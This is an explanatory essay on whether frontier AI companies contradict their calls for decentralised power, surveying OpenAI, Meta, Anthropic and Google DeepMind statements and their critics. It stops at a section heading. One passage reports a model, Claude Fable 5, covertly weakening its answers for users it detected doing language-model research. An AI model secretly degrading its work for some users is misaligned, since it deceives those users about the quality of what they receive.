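# Are AI companies hypocritical to call for decentralised power while building frontier AI?

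## What AI companies have promised about spreading power

Several of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have argued in public that power over AI should not end up in a few hands. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made the sharpest contrast between concentrated and decentralised power. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), described two possible futures in *Our principles*. In one, power belongs to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" (AI that goes well beyond human ability). In the other, people hold it "in a decentralized way". Altman thought the second future much better, though OpenAI is, on any reasonable count, one of that small handful of companies.

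Critics call this hypocrisy, and the same question arises for Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have also written about who should hold power over AI. How well the accusation fits each company depends on what it has committed to, and the companies have made different commitments.

Power is decentralised when many people and institutions hold it, can act independently and can check one another. It is concentrated when a few companies, governments or people can decide for everyone else, with little check on them.

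### Frontier systems and who controls them

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Its core is a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or "weights". Developers set these numbers by training, which means running enormous quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips. They need more chips afterwards to answer users' requests. People in the industry call the chips and the data centres that house them "compute", and it accounts for much of the cost of being at the frontier.

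In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its research director, told colleagues in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published that academic groups had once been able to compete with Google, because a big cluster of chips let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones. Engineers had since learned to use hundreds of processors for a single experiment, which could be a hundred times bigger than one machine could run in similar time. Sutskever estimated that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do.

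That estimate now looks modest. Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026 alone, according to Wealth Professional's *Zuckerberg's AI vision collides with Meta's $135bn spending reality* (2026). The figure covers the whole company, so it overstates what Meta spends on frontier models. Still, few organisations could afford to spend on that scale, and Meta's own free cash flow fell by 91% in a year, to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026.

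AI companies can release a model as closed or open-weight. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, called weights. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, though it released two open-weight ones in 2025, as Wheatley (2026) noted in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...* Anthropic, which makes Claude, had released no open-weight models by August 2026. Nearly all major Chinese developers publish their weights.

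Access to an AI system means being able to use it on terms that someone else sets, whereas control means deciding who may use it, for what, at what price, and whether it stays on. A small firm that builds its product on a closed model has only access, so if the developer raises the price, forbids the firm's line of business or retires the model, the firm can complain or go elsewhere. Publishing the weights gives away some control, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. But the developer still decides whether to release a better version, and whoever holds the copy still needs chips to run it.

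### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

The worry about concentrated power predates any of the products. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis leads, the year before. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

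Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Its goal was to benefit "humanity as a whole" without needing to make money for investors.

The announcement's best-known sentence exists in two versions. On OpenAI's website today, it expresses the belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch, it ends with "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, also has the longer wording. The word "safely" matters because critics and defenders both appeal to the founding promise, and the original wording already allowed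 OpenAI to hold something back on grounds of safety.

OpenAI's wording shifted a second time soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017 gave its aim as ensuring that "AI's benefits" are as widely and evenly distributed as possible, whereas in 2015 it had aimed to spread AI itself. The later promise is weaker, because a company can spread the benefits of a technology, for instance through cheap services, while keeping the technology to itself.

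### The 2017 emails and the charter

By early 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for compute, and that summer they and Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. They then disagreed over who would control it. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive. Musk was somewhat more qualified in a September 2017 email, where he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and outlined a sixteen-member board on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

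Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, doubted that the arrangement would loosen. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, and argued that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

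Musk broke off the talks within minutes and left OpenAI's board the following February. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI 'dictatorship'* traces Altman's rise to chief executive back to this struggle. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, so the selection probably favours the company. Still, the fear of one-man control looks sincere, because the people who raised it did so in private, when it could have cost them their main backer.

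The same correspondence shows that OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent anyone from dominating AGI but also wanted to be well ahead of everyone else. In July 2017, ten weeks before the email about dictatorship, Sutskever wrote that to be "in the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI should have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The founders seem to have felt little tension between the two aims, at least until they had to settle who would be in charge. Brockman did see that OpenAI's position depended on trust. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he told Musk in January 2018, and he put trying to remain a nonprofit first among the ways to keep it. OpenAI announced a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control in March 2019.

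In 2018 OpenAI published a charter setting out the principles it would follow on the way to AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised in the charter to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power".

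People often quote the last three words alone, which makes the promise sound wider than it is. OpenAI promised only not to enable certain uses of AI, which doesn't limit its own size or capability, and "unduly" leaves room for some concentration. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI committed to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because it thought advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It also warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research.

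One clause in OpenAI's charter limits its pursuit of the lead. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival's values and approach to safety qualified.

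It is still fair to hold OpenAI to the wording of the 2018 charter, including its limits. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that requires the new for-profit company to publish the charter. The nonprofit keeps control of that company and the sole power to appoint its directors.

### OpenAI's promises in 2026

Altman's April 2026 principles go further than the charter. The first of the five, "Democratization", commits OpenAI to resisting AI's tendency to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". For Altman, this means that everyone should have access to AI and that key decisions about it should be made through democratic processes, "not just" by AI labs.

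Only the second part, on democratic decisions, is about control, and it is much vaguer than the first. Altman described products, cheaper computing and a great deal of infrastructure to provide access, but he named no process for making decisions democratically and did not say which decisions he meant. In a later principle, he expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also reserved the right to change course, saying he could imagine periods when OpenAI would give up some of its users' empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand AI's effects. He promised to be open about such changes and accepted that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny".

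In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, widened the list of those who should not monopolise power. They wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that they did not want to see it "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". They hoped for a future in which many people, companies, communities and countries can "build, benefit, and hold power". Holding power means more than using a service, but the essay's corresponding concrete goal is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and it goes straight from the broad distribution of power to the conclusion that access matters. Whether access is enough to spread power is one of the main points in dispute.

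OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki expected that AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They also supported an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow frontier development when necessary. If governments created it, this organisation would limit OpenAI's own freedom.

Altman returned to the theme in a podcast interview in August. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He worried that fear of AI escaping human control might itself concentrate power, because frightened people would trade liberty for safety. Wheatley read this as a jab at Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent advocate of government regulation. If Wheatley was right, Altman and Amodei each saw the other's remedy as part of the problem.

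### Meta: a balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, published the most sweeping of these statements, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. In it he made "balance of power" the foundation of AI safety. In one thought experiment, he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business competition, and concluded that a capability that is dangerous when only one person has it becomes safe, or at least safer, when everyone does.

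He therefore criticised other laboratories, arguing that the most dangerous scenario is "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", however responsible their reasons. He rejected the idea that a small group of experts should decide what is best for humanity, and wanted several frontier laboratories with different values to check one another.

Meta's specific commitments are easier to test than OpenAI's:

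- It will offer free versions of its AI to billions of people and sell additional compute by auction.
- It will build a private mode in which Meta itself cannot see a user's information.
- It will "resume releasing some open source models soon", with no date and no word on whether its best models will be among them.
- Its independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them.

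Only the last of these constrains Zuckerberg personally. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed, while acknowledging in the same passage that Meta is a "founder-controlled company". The open-source commitment transfers some control to outsiders, to the extent that Meta honours it. Free versions give people access, but the auction will make that access unequal, which fits poorly with the example in which everyone has the same lawyer.

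Zuckerberg's account also makes the spread of power depend on Meta being at or near the front of AI development. He argued that the balance will favor large institutions if laboratories that build AI for companies and governments lead, and individuals if Meta's principles do.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind: checks on the few

Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, is mainly a survey of dangers, including the risk that somebody will use AI to seize power. He ranked those who might do so by how much they worried him, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. "I think the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves," he wrote, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) singled out. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company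 to say.

Amodei reasoned that AI companies control large data centres, train the frontier models and know best how to use them, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. A company could, for example, use its products to "brainwash" its customers, though he thought companies mostly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, could cope with this much capability. He suggested that companies publicly commit never to do certain things, such as stockpiling military hardware or letting single individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability.

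He repeated the concern a month later on an Indian podcast. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

None of this is a call for decentralisation. Amodei wanted public scrutiny of AI companies and firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home. He also wanted to deny China advanced chips, and he looked favourably on a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies achieving predominance in powerful AI. He proposed concentrating power among actors he considers safer and constraining them with rules. So he cannot be accused of breaking a promise to give everyone frontier AI. Critics can still object that building frontier systems adds to a danger he has himself described.

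The nearest equivalent from Google DeepMind is Hassabis' July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis, who OpenAI's founders worried in 2017 might become a dictator, thinks AGI is "probably only a few short years away". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he proposed a new American-led body to screen the most advanced models and, if the dangers mount, coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. His template is FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street brokers under government oversight. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the AI body would vet frontier models before release and the laboratories would fund it.

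Such a body would leave the number of frontier developers about the same but would put a check on all of them, including Google. It is fair to judge Hassabis, like Amodei, by whether he and his company accept real checks when someone offers them. Altman and Zuckerberg set themselves a higher standard by saying that people at large should hold the power.

The general hypocrisy objection is that a company cannot credibly warn against a few companies controlling the most powerful AI while it works to be one of them.

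## The critics' case: the companies are doing what they warn against

The people who make this objection have little else in common. Some are investors and researchers who want AI developers to publish their models. Others are left-wing critics of corporate power, scientists who fear that AI could kill everyone, or officials in the Trump administration. All of them think the companies' conduct contradicts the companies' statements about power, but they disagree about which conduct is the problem and what the companies should do instead.

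### Advocates of open models

Advocates of open-weight models argue that a company centralises power whenever it keeps its best model closed, even for good reasons, because everyone else can then use that model only on the company's terms. Anthropic gave them an example in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Some of these limited the model's use for hacking or biological weapons, but another stopped developers from using it to build competing language models. When Anthropic detected that someone was doing research on language models, it weakened Fable 5's answers without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic promised to be open about such interventions, but it continued to withhold Fable 5's newest abilities from AI researchers.

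In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who once led the research team Google Brain, accused Anthropic of using arguments about safety to hinder potential competitors, and called this "a raw demonstration of power". He did not object to the limits on hacking and bioweapons. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding its customers to write rival software with its tools. He also thought Anthropic was being ungrateful, because the whole field, Anthropic included, had benefited from open research, above all from Google Brain's paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

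Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was less bothered by Anthropic's decision than by the way "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", as he wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and understands why people who fear them want to centralise access. But he thinks this creates a "permissioned frontier", where a scientist can do leading work only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories or getting its consent. He contrasted this with the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that nobody needed a telephone company's approval to build on them.

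Amodei is particularly vulnerable to this criticism because he had already agreed with much of it. In November 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", as Rogelberg (2025) reported. Seven months later his own company, Anthropic, was deciding, at first in secret, which researchers could fully use its model. The outcry made Anthropic more open, but the company decided how far to retreat and kept the restriction in place.

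Soon afterwards the US government went further. The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and Anthropic responded by switching Fable 5 off for everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the export controls kept the Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Ng thought the government's move was an even greater demonstration of power than Anthropic's, and expected other countries to look for AI that no one could take away from them. Britain's government did start to assess what losing access to American frontier models would cost its economy.

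Yann LeCun, one of the best-known advocates of open research, compared the American restrictions to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said at a trade fair in Paris, TechCentral.ie reported. He was criticising the government more than Anthropic. Still, the episode supports the case against closed models in general, because whoever controls a closed model can shut it off, and the state can pressure them to do so. Nobody could have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

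The same complaint applies to OpenAI and Meta. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that OpenAI approved its 2025 open-weight release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models, which included OpenAI's own GPT-5, released two days later. It also notes that Meta delayed releasing its largest open model, and warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "a new form of digital feudalism". If a developer always keeps its best model closed, publishing an older or weaker one spreads some capability but leaves the developer's lead intact.

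### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The argument over open models intensified on 24 July 2026, amid reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on its website. Meta, Amazon and about 200 other companies and organisations signed it. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined.

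Much of the letter is about economics. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without paying to train one, sharing their data or depending on a single supplier. The signatories argued that competition between many such users keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

The letter's argument about safety is more contentious. The signatories acknowledged that nobody can take back published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models are not safe by default either, since they can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders can't see. If society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open models let many more people look for flaws, and they give defenders tools comparable to those attackers have.

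Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter that they widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He said a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about his two main fears.

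His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military domination or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the model's weights. His other fear is that somebody will misuse a powerful model, or that the model will not do what its developers intend. He did think open weights carry a higher risk of this, because developers can't monitor or withdraw a published model.

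Amodei rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

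His denial that he wants a ban is credible, but it doesn't refute the charge. Chinese developers currently dominate open-weight AI, so restrictions on chips and distillation would slow many of the companies that publish the strongest open models. A testing regime could also delay open releases longer than closed ones, because only the developer of a closed model can fix problems after release. Axios reported that critics also find Anthropic an awkward opponent of distillation, given that it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

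Signing the letter, on the other hand, required very little of OpenAI and Google. The signatories asked the government for compute for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and restraint in regulating open models, but none of them promised to publish anything. Axios observed that Anthropic was left alone to defend a business model that all three companies still depend on. Nvidia has a clear commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips they run on, and so do Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because they rent those chips out. Declining to sign shows that Anthropic disagreed with the others about policy, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic keeps tighter control of its best models than OpenAI and Google do.

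### Baker, Sacks and a remark that Anthropic denies

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker made a more sensational accusation on *All-In*, a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser. Baker said "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some ...". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported that Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who gets access to very powerful AI.

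Anthropic denies that Amodei said anything of the kind. Its communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* Baker thanked Douglas for the correction but said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it was "consistent with Dario's public messaging". His reply is preserved alongside Amodei's own post on the subject. Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the remark himself.

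This claim is hearsay from people Baker did not name, and he largely abandoned it when challenged, so it should be given no weight. Other people's belief in it is evidence of Anthropic's reputation but not of its plans.

Baker and Sacks also made an argument that doesn't depend on the remark. Baker thought concentrating powerful AI among a few companies and governments was more dangerous than distributing it widely. He cited Zuckerberg's essay on the balance of power, which Chan and Ortutay (2026) had covered days before in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Sacks wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

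Sacks's line is effective because it accepts Amodei's claims about the technology and uses them against him. If frontier AI could give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, that is a reason to distrust any exclusive owner, including a well-meaning one. People who take Amodei's warnings seriously therefore have reason not to want Anthropic among the few that control such systems.

The line leaves out the case Amodei had raised in July, in which a capability helps attackers much more than defenders. Spreading a tool for making pandemics doesn't produce a balance of power. Sacks also criticised regulation more than the companies' size. He accused Amodei of regulatory capture, and said that a government agency for AI would hold up models for approval and handicap the United States against China. Amodei answered that the choice between control by a chosen few and wide distribution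 is false, and that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the licence.

Most of the critics who favour open models have something to gain. Baker is chief investment officer of Atreides Management, and Konwinski's company is Databricks. Both firms signed the July letter. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap models they can modify. Sacks is a venture capitalist and a political ally of the president. Zuckerberg, whom Baker cited as an authority, competes directly with Anthropic. These interests do not make the critics wrong about closed models, but when they speak for the public, they also speak for businesses that would buy less from Anthropic if open models were better.

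### Critics of corporate power

Other critics see open and closed models as two ways for the same companies to sell the same product, and say that "democratising" AI means finding more customers for it.

In *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* (2026), the technology news site The Decoder pointed out that Altman's April principles set a few companies against "the people" without mentioning another possibility, a varied market of competing providers. Altman emphasised giving users access, and by that reasoning OpenAI could remain a central provider and still present itself as a means of decentralisation. The Decoder also asked how democratic decisions about AI were supposed to work when AI laboratories were putting millions into lobbying through Super PACs, the American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

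Altman and Pachocki's June essay partly answered the first complaint, since it talked of many people and countries holding power, but it did not address the second. It is awkward for a company to want the public to decide about AI while paying to influence whom the public elects, although every large industry pays to influence elections.

Tim Scott made the most developed argument of this kind in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026), an essay for the progressive outlet Truthout. Scott compared the open-weights letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published four days later in which AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Scott thought the two letters, though seemingly opposed, pointed towards the same two-tier arrangement, in which AI spreads through every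 workplace and public service while a few companies continue to own the most powerful systems and the infrastructure they run on.

Scott argued that downloading an open-weights model gives people a corporate product to use and adapt, but usually not the full training code or a detailed account of the training data, both of which the standard definition of open-source AI requires. They also gain no say over the data centres, the working conditions of the people who label the data, or how governments and employers use the model. Scott accepted that researchers in poorer countries might gain some real independence this way. But he argued that large organisations have the chips, private records and specialists to do much more with a free model than an individual can, including monitoring people.

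Scott was just as suspicious of the proposal to slow down. The signatories did not specify who would decide that development must slow, or what would trigger the decision. Governments depend on the companies for expertise, so the companies creating the danger would end up helping to define it and write the rules. Scott also pointed out that Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed the open-weights letter while some of their employees and executives signed the one proposing a slowdown. He saw no contradiction in this for the companies, since a company can profit both from wide use of AI across the economy and from keeping its best systems to itself.

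That observation is the strongest part of the essay. It explains why companies with closed frontier models were happy to endorse openness, which the open-model critics struggle to account for. Scott also traced the industry's beliefs to eugenics, a far more disputable claim, but his point about ownership doesn't depend on it.

The other half of the critics' case is about consent. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) accused AI companies of professing support for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Torres has long criticised the ideas that motivate many in the AI industry.

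In October 2026, while explaining how OpenAI's approach to safety restrictions differs from Anthropic's, Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Mackenzie Austin wrote in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." Austin also cited a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place.

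A poll is not a vote, and people rarely give formal consent to a new technology before companies sell it. Hundreds of millions of people have also chosen to use chatbots, but using a product doesn't mean agreeing to the risks that its maker's next product will impose on everyone, including people who never use it. Altman has said that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes, so it is reasonable to ask him which process approved this trade. Austin also admitted that few people have clearly described a more democratic alternative.

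Fortune (2026) reported in June that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill that would give the government 50% ownership of AI companies. Sacks objects to centralised AI but opposed the bill, perhaps because he would regard state ownership as a worse form of centralisation. He conceded that the idea appeals to people, including conservatives, and Trump hinted that he liked it.

### Critics who fear catastrophe

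Some critics worry more about whether humanity will survive advanced AI than about who will own it. They take the companies' warnings at face value and ask why people who believe those warnings keep building the technology.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, covered the resignation that month in its newsletter, *AISN #81*. The same issue reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. For most other products, such an estimate from a senior employee would be enough to stop development.

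On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed the deep learning methods behind modern AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A frontier company needs talented researchers and a reputation for care, and employees who stay because they are worried about safety provide both. They may make each model somewhat safer while helping the company build the next one sooner. Bengio has no frontier product to sell, but he does have a modest interest, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit safety laboratory that could recruit people who take his advice.

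These critics sometimes point to Anthropic's origins. Several of its founders had worked directly on scaling up or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, the early OpenAI language models that showed how much the technology could improve through size alone. The critics argue that these founders helped start the race they now cite as a reason to keep competing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January essay as essentially affirming a commitment to racing, on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

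LeCun made a similar accusation, but held the opposite belief about the danger. When he was chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, someone asked him whether Amodei was a pessimist about AI or a promoter of it. "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'," LeCun answered, according to The Decoder. He offered two explanations: either Amodei was dishonest or morally corrupt, or he thought that only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with AI.

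LeCun and Bengio both see a conflict between Amodei's warnings and his work. LeCun thinks the warnings are exaggerated and would have Amodei drop them and carry on, while Bengio thinks the danger is real and would have people stop the work. Pointing out the inconsistency doesn't show which of them is right, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. LeCun's list of explanations also omits an obvious one, that Amodei believes AI is dangerous and sincerely thinks his involvement makes it less so. He could be wrong about that without being corrupt or vain.

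These critics also face the question of how much one resignation, or one company's withdrawal, would achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a worldwide and indefinite ban on frontier AI research, according to the magazine Arc. Soares compared talk of managing the risk to discussing gravity in a car heading for a cliff. Only governments could impose such a ban. *Pacing the Frontier* also called for governments to act, but it asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate stop. Most of the employees who signed it presumably stayed in their jobs. Whether that is hypocritical depends on how much difference their leaving would make.

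### The Pentagon dispute

The critics described so far want AI companies to have less power, or none. Pentagon officials complained that Anthropic had tried to exercise power over the government.

The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in July that there was "no AI company more hostile to the warfighter".

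The strongest version of the officials' case is about democracy. Voters choose the government, Congress funds and oversees the armed forces, and the law already limits what soldiers and spies may do. If a chief executive can add his own limits, an unelected person has a veto over national defence. On this view, a supplier that wants the government's business should leave policy to the government. Amodei also seemed to be insisting on making one of the big decisions about AI himself, although he had said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making them.

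Anthropic replies that it was refusing to support two particular uses, not trying to govern. A company that declines to help with mass surveillance does not stop the government from using another supplier that will. The refusal was also consistent with Amodei's stated views. In January he had argued for firm limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home, and the surveillance condition was an attempt to secure such a limit by contract.

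OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his employees that the deal was "safety theater" and that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not given "dictator-style praise to Trump", according to The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026). Both companies had a commercial interest in how the contrast between them looked, and the administration had an obvious political interest in making an example of a critic.

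Courts have split over the blacklisting. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

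The majority's reasoning is close to what Ng and Konwinski say about closed models. The Pentagon had access to Claude, but Anthropic kept control of it. A start-up in that position worries that its supplier will change the terms, and an army has more reason to worry. One company's refusal would hardly matter if the government had dozens of equally good suppliers, but only a handful are at the frontier. The concentration that Amodei warns about therefore gives his own moral objections more power over the government.

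Even so, the state looked much the stronger party in this dispute. It could have stopped at buying from someone else, but it also blacklisted Anthropic, and a few months later its export controls took Anthropic's leading models offline worldwide. Anyone worried about a few people deciding for everyone else has to worry about governments too, and a supplier's right to refuse is one check on them.

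### What the critics want the companies to do

No company could satisfy all of these critics. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, Ng and LeCun would be pleased, but Coxon and Bengio would presumably be horrified, because nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. Scott has the same worry about published weights. The release would also give the model to the foreign users whom the Commerce Department shut out in June.

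If Anthropic stopped building frontier models, it would meet the demand of critics who fear catastrophe. But advocates of open models would get no new model to download, and the Pentagon would lose Anthropic as a supplier more completely than it did in February. Unless Anthropic's rivals stopped too, fewer companies would control frontier AI.

Giving way to the state would suit the Pentagon, but it would also concentrate power over AI further, which Sacks and Baker say they fear, and Scott regards the government as the industry's partner in surveillance and war. Breaking up the companies or bringing them into public ownership would address Scott's complaint about who owns AI, but neither would make the technology safer. A government that owned half of every laboratory might also be less inclined to slow them down.

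Some of the demands are compatible. Sanders wants public ownership and, Common Dreams reported, has also called for progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with frontier-scale compute, where scientists could work without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez likewise reject the choice between trusting a few laboratories and letting powerful open models spread without oversight.

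Such compromises have limits. A very powerful system cannot be open, anonymous and safe for everyone at once, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (2026) argues. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, somebody has to check who is using it, and whoever does that has power over everyone else.

No company can defend itself by pointing out that the critics contradict one another, because each company has to answer only for its own stated principles. OpenAI and Meta said that people at large should hold power over AI, so the complaints about closed models and ownership count most against them. Anthropic has said more about catastrophe than about decentralisation, so it most needs to answer Coxon's question of why it keeps building AI.

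## The companies' case: building frontier AI is compatible with spreading power

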